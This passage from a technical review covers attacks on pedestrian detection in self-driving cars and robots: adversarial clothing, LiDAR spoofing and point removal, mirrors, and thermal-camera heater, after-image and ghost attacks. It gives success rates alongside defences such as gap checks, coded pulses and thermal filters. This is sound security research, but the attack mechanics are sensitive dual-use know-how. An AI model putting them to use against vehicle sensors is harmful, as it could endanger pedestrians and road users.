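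Requiring a figure to persist works better against something brief, such as a picture flashed onto the road, but a projection that stays in place passes the check. A car moving at speed $v$ travels a distance of $vn/r$ while it waits for $n$ images from a camera that takes $r$ images a second. At 50 km/h, it travels 3.5 metres while waiting for five images at 20 a second. A child who runs out from between parked cars also appears suddenly, and the check then uses up distance the car needs for braking.

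### Clothing that hides its wearer

A printed pattern can have the opposite effect and lower a detector's confidence in a real person. To see how, take a much simplified detector that multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a learned weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

If a linear detector gives each pixel a weight $w_i$, a shirt that changes each pixel by $\delta_i$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. On an ordinary checked shirt, some terms raise the score and others lower it, so they largely cancel, and their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels. A designer who knows the weights can choose every change to lower the score, so the sum grows in proportion to the number of pixels. For a shirt that covers 4,000 pixels, the designed pattern has about 63 times the effect of a random one of the same strength. Real detectors are not linear,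 but a designer can use their response to small changes in much the same way.

The pattern must also survive printing, folds, changes of light and the camera's limited resolution. Designers therefore typically look for one that lowers the average score over many simulated conditions:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[s\big(x \oplus t(\delta)\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is an image of the wearer, $t$ is a random combination of distance, angle, lighting and creases, and $\oplus$ means that the software pastes the altered pattern onto the clothes. Wei and colleagues explain that faint changes work well in digital images but tend to disappear before they reach a real sensor. A physical pattern has to be strong, so people can usually see it. The researchers describe a trade-off between how well a pattern works, how little it stands out and how many conditions it survives.

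The earliest attack on person detection in the table dates from 2019 and used a printed patch. Patterned clothing followed in 2020. All seven clothing attacks in the table target person detectors, six in visible light and one meant for thermal cameras.

In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the patterned T-shirt hid its wearer far better at long range than close up, even though the camera resolves the print better at close range. With an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60° lens, a 40-centimetre print spans about 66 pixels at 10 metres and 22 at 30 metres. The shirt probably works better at long range because a distant pedestrian gets a lower detection score to begin with, so a smaller drop takes it below the threshold.

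Angle probably matters just as much for a car. A person crossing the road is side-on to the traffic, so a print on the chest is mostly out of view. An attacker would need a pattern that works all the way round the garment. Lighting also affects the result, because headlamps and street lamps alter the printed colours. A success rate measured on people facing the camera in daylight is therefore a poor guide to the result for a pedestrian crossing at dusk. The 2026 tests of transferable patches covered each combination of distance and angle separately, which is closer to what an engineer needs.

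One countermeasure, adversarial training, is to train the detector on such patterns with the correct label. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) also lists random changes to the image before detection and methods that strip out fine detail. These take computing time and often reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Wei and colleagues warn that most earlier defences of this improvised kind fail against an attacker who has full knowledge of the model and can design a new pattern to evade them.

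Depth sensing is a stronger defense against patterns printed on clothing because ink does not change the shape of a body. A LiDAR still records a person-shaped cluster of points from the wearer. This helps only if the software treats the cluster as an obstacle even when the camera system does not detect a person.

### How LiDAR turns time into distance

In the common type of LiDAR, each pulse covers the distance to the target twice before it returns after a time $\Delta t$, so

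$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A person 10 metres away returns the pulse after about 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and an error of one nanosecond shifts the point by 15 centimetres. The sensor repeats this in many directions, and the resulting points form the point cloud that the detector searches for people.

The formula works only if the pulse is the sensor's own and took a straight path. The sensor must also keep the right return when several arrive.

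### False returns that add an object

The light detector in a LiDAR cannot distinguish the sensor's own pulses from those of another laser. If another laser's pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point 10 metres away in the direction it is facing. An attacker who only responds to each pulse cannot create a point closer to the sensor than he is, because his pulse arrives no sooner than an echo from his position would. To make an object appear between himself and the sensor, he has to predict when the sensor will fire next. This is possible with older spinning sensors because they fire in a fixed rhythm.

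However, a few false points do not by themselves make the software detect an object. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) injected points indoors without tailoring them to the detector. None of the attempts made Baidu's Apollo software register an obstacle, because a real car returns many more points over a much wider angle. Using the detector's internal parameters to arrange the points raised the success rate to about 75%.

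*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explains why a few injected points can make a detector report a car that isn't there. A car just ahead should return about 2,000 points, but detectors accepted 60. Their training data included many cars that returned only a few points because other vehicles partly hid them. The detectors learned that a sparse cluster can be a car, but not that something must be standing in front of such a car. Sun and colleagues exploited this without access to the detectors' parameters. They measured how many points they could inject into an older 16-line sensor, then added such points to about 15,000 recorded scans from KITTI, a standard collection of street data. The phantom cars appeared 5 to 8 metres ahead, and the attack succeeded around 80% of the time on three detectors.

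The countermeasure CARLO checks whether a detected object blocks the laser as a real one would. A solid car stops the pulses that hit it, so there should be little empty space inside its bounding box and few points directly behind it. CARLO works with existing detectors and reduced the attack's success rate to 5.5%. A redesigned detector called SVF, which also examines the scan from the sensor's own viewpoint, reduced it to 2.3% but requires developers to train a new model.

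Sun and colleagues tested only cars, and the result may not carry over to phantom pedestrians, because a person is a much smaller target. A pedestrian 10 metres away produces about 70 points (14 columns by five lines) on a 16-line sensor like theirs, and their equipment could inject 200. An attacker could in principle fill in the whole figure and leave none of the gaps that CARLO detects. The same person would produce several hundred points on a 128-line sensor, so higher resolution itself provides some protection.

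Zhang and colleagues consider phantoms closer than 5 metres still difficult to create on modern sensors, and a car brakes hard only for something close. But they point out that a phantom moving steadily at medium range can cause the prediction software to forecast a collision, and the planner then brakes for an object that never came near. The attacker has to keep the phantom consistent over many scans, so tracking objects over time is a useful check, though it leaves the car less distance to react, as it does with cameras.

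### False returns that erase a person

Two design choices, each sensible on its own, can make a LiDAR miss a real pedestrian. Several surfaces can each reflect part of the same pulse, but many sensors keep only the strongest return by default. The sensor and the driving software also discard points closer than a minimum distance, because raindrops and the car's own roof produce spurious returns at close range. This minimum is 40 centimetres in one common sensor and as much as 2 metres in some software settings.

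In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) describe how a false return can hide a pedestrian from LiDAR. The false return is stronger than the pedestrian's echo and replaces it. The filter then discards the false return because it appears too close to the sensor, which leaves no point in the pedestrian's direction. Setting the sensor to record two returns per pulse did not prevent this in their test.

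On an older 16-line spinning sensor, the attack could clear a 45° sector indoors from 2.5 metres away. In outdoor tests at distances of up to 10 metres, the effect weakened with distance and was weaker in daylight than at night. In one outdoor trial, a pedestrian crossed in front of a stationary car, 4 metres from the sensor, with the attacker's device 8 metres away at the roadside. All the points on the pedestrian disappeared while he was inside the affected sector.

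They then tried moving platforms, with these success rates:

| Platform and target | All points removed | At least 95% removed | At least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 0.1 m/s, pedestrian 5 m ahead | 85.4% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Car at about 5 km/h, traffic cone 5 m ahead | 83.6% | 89.1% | 92.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 92.7% is for the traffic cone and a car moving at walking pace. The rates appear to be per scan rather than per approach. Aiming at a small sensor on a car travelling at 50 km/h is much harder, and Cao and colleagues list this as one of the limits of their equipment.

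However, an attacker does not need to remove every point. Cao and colleagues simulated the attack on KITTI scans of 100 pedestrians. Removing all of the pedestrians' points required clearing an 8° sector, but Apollo's confidence fell below its detection threshold at 3°, and the PointPillars detector's did at 2°. In a driving simulator with a top speed of 32 km/h, the car could hit an obstacle that was hidden for only 40% of the drive. That simulation assumed that the attack removed every point within the affected sector.

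CARLO makes this attack slightly easier. With PointPillars alone, Cao and colleagues had to remove points across an average of 3.34° before the detector lost a pedestrian. With CARLO added, 2.7° was enough, because CARLO classified the few remaining points as a fake object and deleted them. Any check that removes fake objects could also remove what is left of a real person, so it should be tested on partly hidden pedestrians as well as on attacks.

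An attack that removes a solid object from the point cloud still leaves the object's shadow, the area behind it that no pulse reaches. Cao and colleagues look for shadows that don't match any detected object. On 80 attacked and 80 normal scenes, this check caught 91.2% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 17.5% of the normal scenes. At ten scans a second, that would mean almost two false alarms every second, too many for the check to be used to trigger the brakes. It also takes a lot of computing.

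Their other check is simpler and works far better. The attack removes points at every height in a given direction, including those on the ground, so the software sorts the points by horizontal direction and flags any gap wider than 1°. This caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and passed 99.98% of more than 7,480 normal scenes, taking about 8 milliseconds per scan. At ten scans a second, a false alarm rate of 0.02% means about seven false alarms an hour, which is tolerable if an alarm only slows the car. Wet roads and open ground return fewer pulses, so false alarms may well be more frequent there.

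The gap check cannot detect added objects, because they leave no gap. An attacker with finer control than Cao and colleagues had might also erase a distant pedestrian without triggering the check, because a person half a metre wide spans slightly less than 1° at 30 metres.

### Pulses that an attacker cannot predict

Adding an object and erasing one in this way both depend on precise timing. To appear within 40 centimetres of the sensor, a false return has to arrive less than 2.7 nanoseconds after the real pulse leaves. If the sensor randomly delays each pulse by up to 100 nanoseconds, the false points scatter over 15 metres and most fall outside the zone that the filter discards.

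Manufacturers already had a reason to randomise timing, since it keeps neighbouring LiDARs from disturbing one another. In a table by Guesmi and Shafique, five of six newer sensors randomise their timing and none of the three older ones does. The older group includes the 16-line model that Cao and colleagues attacked, so their results do not transfer directly to newer sensors. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which uses injected points to mislead a robot about its own position, acknowledges that its attack assumes a known scan pattern and may work poorly against sensors that randomise their pulses.

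Random timing does not stop a high-frequency attack, in which the attacker sends so many pulses that some arrive in every listening period, whenever it begins. He can no longer create a convincing fake object, but he can hide the real echoes among his own pulses. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the point cloud then becomes almost random, with too little structure left to recover the scene from the points alone. The paper instead uses the full waveform, the complete record of the light received, so the sensor must keep far more data than a list of points.

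This attack is a serious problem for detecting people. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Sato and colleagues removed objects from the point clouds of most of the newer sensors they tested. The machine can at least slow down when it detects that its point cloud has turned to noise, but it still can't determine whether someone is in front of it.

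Some sensors code their signal by sending pulses in pairs with a random interval and accepting only returns with the same interval. But in a flood of false pulses, two will often be about the right time apart by chance. If the correct interval is 300 nanoseconds, a sensor that allows some tolerance may accept a false pair 290 nanoseconds apart. Nonaka and colleagues report that Sato and colleagues defeated coded sensors in 2025 at high speed and long distance.

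Nonaka and colleagues therefore also vary the relative strength of the two pulses. For shot $k$ the sensor chooses an interval $\Delta t_k$ and a strength ratio $r_k$ at random, and accepts a returning pair only if

$$|\Delta\hat t - \Delta t_k| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat r - r_k| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\Delta\hat t$ and $\hat r$ are the measured values and $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are tolerances. A dark coat weakens both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio survives the trip as long as the receiver is not overloaded. False pulses that match the interval will usually have the wrong ratio.

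Nonaka and colleagues tested the idea indoors on a pedestrian 40 metres away. Under a high-frequency attack, the sensor lost every point without the code but kept 73% with it, enough for the pedestrian to reappear. They scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the code to the recordings afterwards, so the chip did not perform the check live. The experiment shows that pulse strength can separate real echoes from false ones, but not whether a moving sensor can do this in real time.

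The method needs a new laser driver and receiver, so an owner cannot add it to an existing LiDAR with a software update. The prototype detected dark targets only up to 50 metres away, less than the 78 metres a car needs to stop from 100 km/h. Nonaka and colleagues attribute this limit to the optics of their test set-up. They also say that stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would require a different defence. Another type of LiDAR, which sends a continuous beam of changing frequency and responds mainly to its own light, resists pulses from other sources better but costs more.

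Older proposals also have drawbacks. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) lists sensors with overlapping views, a narrower receiving angle and pulses sent in random directions as defenses. Overlapping sensors force the attacker to deceive several devices at once, but they multiply the price.

### Mirrors

A mirror defeats coded pulses because the light it returns really is the sensor's own. If a pulse travels a distance $d_{LM}$ to a mirror and then $d_{MS}$ to another surface, and comes back the same way, the sensor calculates

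$$d = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

and places the point straight ahead, behind the mirror. With a mirror 5 metres away that reflects a wall 7 metres from it, the LiDAR reports a surface 12 metres away where there may be nothing at all. If the mirror instead sends the pulse towards the sky, no echo returns. If it sends the pulse to the ground, the software may take the result for empty road.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects with a 128-line LiDAR on the roof of a car, in a closed car park in dry daylight. To hide an object, they placed a 60-by-40-centimetre mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 metres from the stationary car. They made two ten-second recordings at each of four mirror angles, and the cone was missing from the point cloud at every angle.

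An opaque board would also have hidden the cone, but the board would have produced its own cluster of LiDAR points and the car would have stopped for it. The mirror left no obstacle in the car's map, which marked the space as free. Yahia and colleagues did not try to hide a person, and a mirror large enough to hide an adult would be much harder to place unnoticed.

To create a phantom obstacle, the researchers drove towards mirrors of different sizes at 8 km/h from about 20 metres away. Autoware, an open-source driving system, labelled the reflection from two mirror tiles as an unknown object. It identified the reflection from four tiles as a car with 65% confidence, which rose to 74% with six tiles. When the software was driving, it stopped for the phantom in every successful trial. The mirror's angle determined how early the phantom appeared, and a late appearance caused abrupt braking.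 In a separate simulation, a car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the vehicle behind ran into it.

The phantoms in these trials were cars, but a mirror that reflects a real pedestrian can produce a very good phantom pedestrian. A glass shopfront may do this without any attacker. Someone walking along the pavement 3 metres from the window then appears to walk 3 metres inside the shop, with the right shape and natural movement. Tracking over time does not expose the phantom, because the reflection moves as steadily as the person.

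Yahia and colleagues suggest comparing LiDAR with a camera because, they say, only the LiDAR detects the phantom. That seems too optimistic, since ordinary mirrors also reflect visible light and a camera close to the LiDAR may see much the same reflection. A thermal camera did better in their trials, where the mirror appeared as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt, but that contrast depends on the weather. They also propose software that would recognise mirror-like returns by their strength and pulse width. They have not built it, and it would first need a large set of scans with labelled materials.

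A second LiDAR helps if it is far enough from the first to have a view past the mirror. Two sensors that detect a wall's reflection in the same flat mirror place the wall at the same spot, so their agreement doesn't show that a wall is there. Sensors on a car sit only a metre or two apart, so this is likely to happen often.

A map offers a simpler check. If it shows a shopfront 8 metres away and the LiDAR detects a pedestrian 11 metres away in the same direction, the pulses either bounced off the glass or passed through it to a customer inside. Either way, nobody is standing in the road at that spot, but if the pulses bounced off the glass, a real person is on the pavement and the car should look for them there. Maps don't show free-standing mirrors, so a car that relies on this check will still brake for a phantom pedestrian reflected in one.

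## Checking thermal cameras

A mannequin can have the height and depth of a person, but it is rarely as warm. A thermal camera may therefore help check whether a motionless figure detected by both a colour camera and a LiDAR is a person. However, detection in thermal images relies on a person differing in brightness from the background, and that difference depends on the weather, the person's clothes and the temperature of everything else in the image.

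### From heat to grey levels

Every surface emits infrared radiation. The power it emits per square metre, over all wavelengths, is

$$P = \varepsilon \sigma T^4,$$

where $T$ is the absolute temperature, $\sigma$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that compares the surface with an ideal emitter. Skin at 33 °C emits about 19% more than an equally good emitter at 20 °C. An exhaust pipe at 240 °C with the same emissivity emits almost eight times as much as the skin. Polished metal has a low emissivity, so it can look cold to the camera when it is hot.

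The radiation first passes through a lens of germanium or zinc selenide, because ordinary glass blocks these wavelengths. For the same reason, a thermal camera generally cannot detect a person behind a shop window or inside a closed car.

A thermal camera has a bolometer array behind its lens, a grid of tiny elements that warm slightly as they absorb radiation. The camera measures this warming electrically. The elements also respond to the camera's own temperature, each a little differently, so a false pattern slowly builds up across the picture. To remove it, the camera gives each pixel its own gain and offset and re-estimates them every few minutes. Some cameras do this by closing a shutter, since every pixel should give the same reading when it faces a uniform surface. Cameras for vehicles commonly estimate the correction from the scene instead, by averaging many images. This works if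 the scene changes enough for the objects in it to average out.

The last step is to compress the raw values, which typically have 14 or 16 bits and so allow 16,384 or 65,536 levels per pixel. The software reduces these to 256 grey levels because most detectors started as networks trained on ordinary photographs, which have 256 levels per colour. It usually applies equalization, which assigns more of the grey levels to the parts of the range where they improve contrast.

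After these steps, a grey level no longer corresponds to a fixed temperature. A woman whose skin temperature stays the same can look nearly white in a picture of a cold street and dark grey in one that includes a hot engine. A rule that accepts only figures between 30 and 36 °C would have to use the raw values, and even those depend on emissivity and on how well the camera corrects for drift.

### A hot object that dims everyone else

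Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues found weaknesses in thermal cameras' lenses, drift correction and compression, which they presented in *The Heat is On* at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. The work is relevant to real products, since the robotaxi company Zoox, the delivery company Nuro and the drone makers DJI and Skydio all use thermal cameras.

Researchers tested three cameras (the FLIR Boson, the InfiRay T2S and the FPV XK-C130), three detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN) and two fusion models that combine thermal and visible images. In some tests, they measured the effect of a small heater, whose heat drivers and pedestrians cannot see, and added that effect digitally to recorded street images. In others, they placed the heater outdoors and mounted the cameras on a ground robot or on a car that drove at up to 40 km/h. They assumed that the attacker has no access to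 the vehicle but knows how the camera processes its images, which can largely be learned from manuals and data sheets.

The weakness in compression is the simplest to calculate. When the software compresses linearly, it stretches the range between the coldest and the hottest pixel over the available grey levels. For the T2S, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that this formula fits:

$$I_{out} = 0.83 \times 255 \times \frac{I - I_{min}}{I_{max} - I_{min}}.$$

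If the coldest pixel in a scene has a raw value of 7,000 and the hottest 10,000, a person at 9,000 and a background at 8,000 differ by about 71 grey levels. If somebody places a hot object in view and the maximum rises to 16,000, they differ by about 24, even though their raw values have not changed. The range is now three times as wide, so the contrast between objects at ordinary temperatures falls to a third. Fine detail is also lost, because each grey level now covers about 43 raw values instead of 14.

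People on a real street may contrast less with the background than the person in the example. Bhupathiraju and colleagues give raw values of 7,000 to 7,500 for people at 30 to 36 °C, or roughly 83 per degree. On that scale, the person in the example is 12 °C warmer than the background. If the difference is only 6 °C, as it might be on a warm evening, the hot object reduces the contrast from 35 grey levels to 12. The outdoor tests took place at scene temperatures of 26 to 33 °C, so the pedestrians probably had little contrast even without the heater. The same heater might impair detection less on a winter night.

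Measurements with the T2S showed the same pattern. A pedestrian's brightness fell by 91% when the heater was 2 metres from the camera and by 50% at 20 metres. The pedestrian's position made no difference, as the formula predicts, because every pixel shares the same minimum and maximum. This distinguishes the attack from an obstruction, which affects only the people behind it.

Equalization is supposed to prevent such a loss. In the common version, called plateau equalization, the software counts how many pixels have each raw value. It cuts off the highest counts at a fixed limit and redistributes the excess. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, a scene with widely spread temperatures may have no count above the limit. The software then has nothing to redistribute and compresses linearly. (In the textbook version of the algorithm, a limit that no count reaches leaves full equalization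 in place, so this explanation may depend on how a manufacturer has implemented it.)

They checked how often ordinary scenes meet this condition. With a limit of 2,500, the counts stayed below it in 19% of the images in FLIR's driving dataset and in 35% and 61% of the images in two other thermal collections, ASL and LTIR. With a limit of 3,500, the shares were 32%, 56% and 70%. On this account, these are the shares of scenes in which one very hot object could reduce the contrast of everything else, not the rates at which pedestrians are missed. The object could be a motorcycle exhaust or the sun, so this could happen without an attacker.

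On FLIR's images, the digitally inserted heater reduced the average precision for pedestrians to below 0.1 for all three detectors, from 0.35 for YOLOv5, 0.30 for YOLOv8 and 0.73 for Faster R-CNN. The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 50%, but these results imply a larger one. The Faster R-CNN result is the most informative, because the other two detectors performed poorly even without the heater. By comparison, another group's YOLOv9 detector scored 0.95 for people on an earlier FLIR collection.

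YOLOv8's score declined more gradually than those of the other two as the heater got hotter. Bhupathiraju and colleagues suspect this is because its original training included random changes in brightness and contrast. Training on artificially compressed thermal images would be easy to try, but it cannot restore detail that the compression removed.

CLAHE, another equalization method, reduces the problem only partly. It adjusts contrast separately in each region of the picture, so a hot object mainly affects people close to it in the image. With the heater digitally placed in the right region, the detectors still missed 66% to 81% of pedestrians. With BBHE, which splits the range of values in two and equalizes each half, they missed 72% to 87%.

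### After-images

The drift correction can create a phantom person. If a hot object stays in the same part of the picture, the averaging counts some of its heat as drift and raises the offset for those pixels. When the object leaves, the camera keeps subtracting the excess, which leaves a dark patch in the shape of the object until a later correction removes it.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues modelled the correction as a moving average,

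$$o_t = \omega\, e_t + (1-\omega)\, o_{t-1},$$

where $o_t$ is the offset after the latest update, $e_t$ is the error that the newest image suggests, and $\omega$ is the weight of that image. For the T2S they estimated $\omega$ at about 0.2. The share of the full effect after $n$ updates is then $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 67% after five updates and 89% after ten. This is why the after-image grows gradually and can trigger a detection when its cause is no longer in view. An investigator who looks at the scene at the moment of the detection would find nothing there.

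In the digital tests, the most effective human-shaped after-images made the detectors report a pedestrian in 91% to 100% of 3,749 images. The figure was darker than its surroundings, but this made little difference, probably because the detectors rely heavily on the outline. A crossing figure with separate arms and legs worked better than one facing the camera.

A tracker could expose many of these phantoms. The after-image is in the camera's pixels, so it keeps the same size and position in the picture while the car moves. A real pedestrian whose height in pixels stayed constant would be at a constant distance, so on a car driving at 40 km/h, the software would calculate that the pedestrian is running ahead at 40 km/h. Bhupathiraju and colleagues scored detectors on individual images, so their results do not include this check. The check fails while the car is stationary, because an after-image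 then looks like somebody standing still in front of the bumper.

### Reflections in the lens

Some of the radiation from a hot object reflects between the surfaces of the lens and forms a second, fainter image known as a ghost. In an ordinary camera, a ghost tends to take the shape of the aperture, often a polygon. The circular aperture and special lens material of a thermal camera preserve the shape of the source, so a human-shaped source produces a human-shaped ghost. It appears upside down relative to the source, on the opposite side of the optical centre:

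$$(x_g, y_g) = (2x_o - x_s,\; 2y_o - y_s).$$

Here $(x_s, y_s)$ is the position of the source in the picture, $(x_o, y_o)$ is the optical centre and $(x_g, y_g)$ is the ghost. If the centre is at (320, 256) and the source at (500, 300), the ghost is at (140, 212).

Outdoors at night, with the Boson and the heater stationary and 1 to 2 metres apart, the ghost produced a false pedestrian in 61% to 100% of images, depending on the detector and the distance. When the robot drove towards the heater at 2.5 km/h, the rate was 76% for Faster R-CNN, 28% for YOLOv5 and 24% for YOLOv8. In their conference talk, Bhupathiraju and colleagues say that ghosts in the other two cameras were too weak to trigger detections. Ghosts are therefore a smaller concern for a moving car than the other two weaknesses, though a slow robot working near hot machinery could plausibly encounter them.

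### Results at 40 km/h

The drives provide better evidence than the altered images because the heat passed through a real camera's lens and electronics. In the contrast test, the car drove from 50 metres away towards a pedestrian standing next to the heater. In the after-image test, the researchers exposed the camera to the heater, then recorded images over a 500-metre drive.

| Camera | Pedestrian missed because of lost contrast | False pedestrian caused by an after-image |
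|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | At least 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93% to 100% | At least 91.8% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43% to 78% | At least 83.6% |

The ranges and minimums are taken across the three detectors. The rates appear to be percentages of images rather than drives. The paper's headline figure of 91% for false obstacles comes from the most vulnerable camera, and the Boson's rate was far lower. The talk gives the T2S a rate of 73% for lost contrast, which conflicts with the paper's 93% to 100%.

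The Boson's 100% result comes from outdoor tests in which Bhupathiraju and colleagues set the camera's equalization limit above the counts in the scene, so that the compression would be linear. It shows how badly detection fails under that condition. The dataset figures above are a better guide to how often the condition might occur on a real road.

A car needs about 16 metres to stop from 40 km/h. A detector that misses the pedestrian in every image of the approach never signals the car to brake. The XK-C130's overall rate of 43% to 78% is harder to interpret because it does not show at what distance the misses occurred. If they were mostly beyond 16 metres, the car could still stop in time.

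In the after-image tests, the heater was half a metre from the T2S and the XK-C130 and 3 metres from the Boson during the exposure. An attacker would need to keep a hot object that close to a particular camera, in the same part of its picture, before the drive began. Larger hot surfaces could produce after-images from farther away, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues did not test them. Warm weather also made after-images harder to produce, because the patch had to be stronger to stand out from the surroundings. The contrast attack does not require this preparation before the drive, so it is probably the more realistic threat to a moving car.

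Adding visible images did not reliably solve the problem. In the digital tests, the researchers altered only the thermal images. Both fusion models had an average precision of at least 0.94 for pedestrians on normal images. Lost contrast reduced this by 0.80 for the fused Faster R-CNN and by 0.31 for DAMSDet. After-images produced a false pedestrian in up to 69.7% of images with the fused Faster R-CNN and 56.4% with DAMSDet, fewer than with the thermal detectors alone. For ghosts, which are brighter than their surroundings, the figures reached 91.1% and 98.0%.

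DAMSDet selects which camera's features to use for each object, and tends to use the thermal ones when the visible image seems uninformative. This is sensible on a dark road, but a strong false thermal signal then outweighs a visible image with nobody in it. The fused Faster R-CNN lost most of its precision even though the pedestrians were still in the visible images, evidently because training had made it depend on heat.

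### Heated, cooled and insulating clothing

A person can also become harder to detect by changing their own heat pattern. Printed clothing that deceives visible-light detectors works on the same principle, but ink hardly shows in a thermal image, so designers have to alter the temperature or emissivity of the surface.

Early attacks used active heat. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026), a survey of thermal attacks, reports that in 2021 a board of small light bulbs reduced a YOLOv3 detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5%. In 2022, the same group made insulating clothing with a pattern resembling a QR code. It worked from several angles and took seven people 15 days to make. In 2023, other researchers used warming and cooling patches, as well as insulating patches with shapes chosen by an algorithm. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that most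 such attacks are designed for a particular pedestrian, pose or scene, and often lose their effect when the person moves, the clothing folds or the viewpoint changes.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues, the group behind the bulbs, tried to overcome this with 3D modelling. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), they built a digital person and coat from real thermal photographs and used an algorithm to arrange insulating patches on the coat. They simulated the result from all sides, at different temperatures and with slightly shifted patches. They then attached real patches to the inside of an ordinary-looking coat.

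Eight volunteers took part in the physical tests. They turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a fixed thermal camera, and the researchers sampled 6,000 images from 100 videos. The YOLOv9 detector missed the wearer in these shares of images:

| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Coat with randomly placed patches | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Coat with optimized patches | 80.1% | 76.9% |

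The coat with random patches served as a control, showing that insulation alone made people somewhat harder to detect but that most of the effect came from how the patches were arranged. Zhu and colleagues also found in earlier work that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. A uniformly cool torso still has a human outline, and the head and hands remain warm.

Against cars, the coat's main limitation is its range. It deceived the detector in more than 78% of images at 3 to 8 metres, but the effect dropped quickly beyond that because the pattern became too small in the picture. Eight metres is far short of the 23 metres a car needs to stop from 50 km/h. The results are more worrying for slow robots and fixed security cameras, which often look for people within 8 metres.

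Posture and weather also affect how well the patches work. In one test the success rate was 81% with the wearer's arms at their sides and 61% with the arms crossed, which covers part of the pattern. Above about 30 °C, the outer surface of the patches gets close to body temperature and the pattern fades, though thermal detection also works poorly in such weather.

The coat was also much less effective against detectors it was not designed against. In the physical tests, its success rate was 50% against YOLOv8 and 19% against DINO, a detector with a different architecture. A second coat, designed against three detectors, raised these rates to 68% and 57%. Keeping the model secret therefore offers some protection, but not much against a designer who prepares for several models.

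Zhu and colleagues tested nine defences in simulation. The best was adversarial training, which meant retraining the detector with images of the patterned clothing, but it only cut the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 75.1%. These images made up a tenth of the training data, and larger shares reduced the detector's average precision on ordinary images by more than 10%. LiDAR is probably a better remedy, as it is for printed clothing.

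Newer patches can change their pattern while in use. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a panel for military camouflage that electrically alters its emissivity to suit the background. This addresses one weakness of fixed designs, which cannot adapt when the wearer walks from a street into woodland.

### Three filters and their limits

Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a separate filter for each of the three weaknesses. A manufacturer needs to address them together, because fixing one can make another worse. Stronger equalization, for example, keeps pedestrians visible but also makes lens ghosts stand out more.

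The contrast filter looks for the narrow spike that a very hot object adds to the pixel counts and excludes that spike when calculating the range. In the worked example, this lowers the maximum from 16,000 back to 10,000 and raises the person's contrast from 24 grey levels back to 71. This works because the raw values still contain the person, so no similar filter can reveal a person hidden behind an obstacle.

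In its introduction, the paper reports that this filter cuts the loss of average precision from 50% to 4%. The detailed test measured detection rates instead, using a motionless pedestrian next to the heater and 100 images at each distance. Faster R-CNN detected the pedestrian in 96.3% of images at 20 metres, 98.1% at 15 metres and 100% at 10 and 5 metres. The researchers also applied the filter to 565 street images that contained only harmless heat sources such as sunlight. The filtered images closely resembled normally processed ones, with a similarity score of 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical, but a detector may not find the same people in both. A large wall that the sun has heated unevenly might also raise the maximum without producing a narrow spike.

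The after-image filter counts how many images in a row a pixel's offset has risen. Once the count reaches a threshold, the camera stops updating that pixel until the offset falls again. This suppressed the after-image on recorded Boson images. In another test, a pedestrian stood 5 metres from the camera for five minutes with the heater present. The filter paused the updates for only 3.6 seconds in total because the pedestrian's small movements kept interrupting the rise. The detector still reported the pedestrian with 92% confidence.

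The threshold comes from the shortest exposure that caused false detections in the outdoor tests, so each camera model needs its own. The filter also assumes that genuine drift does not rise steadily for long. Drift may do so while a camera warms up after starting, and the filter would then suspend the correction when the camera needs it most. Testers should include a cold start and heat sources whose strength varies.

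The ghost filter finds regions with raw values of about 9,500 or more (roughly 80 °C) and darkens the point on the opposite side of the optical centre, where the reflection appears. It removed every ghost in the researchers' tests. People do not trigger it because their raw values are only 7,000 to 7,500. But a real pedestrian could be standing at the darkened point, for instance on the right-hand pavement when a hot engine is on the left, and the filter might then cause the system to miss them. The tests did not cover this case. Lowering the confidence of a detection at that point would be safer than erasing the pixels.

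None of the three filters helps against a heater that really has the shape and temperature of a person. Aaryan and Zhou list such heaters, along with warm and cool clothing, as the main risk that remains after these defences. The lens, drift correction and compression all work properly, and the thermal image is accurate. Test engineers rely on this when they use heated dummies. A thermal camera that rejected every such figure would probably also reject some people.

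## Checking radar and radio sensing of movement, breathing and heartbeat

A heater with the shape and temperature of a person can pass for one in a thermal image, but it doesn't breathe. Radar can detect a chest rising and falling from several metres away, in the dark and through some walls, so it can help check whether a warm, motionless figure is a person. But radar measures a change in distance, and the software relies on the assumption that a living body caused it.

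### Distance from frequency, movement from phase

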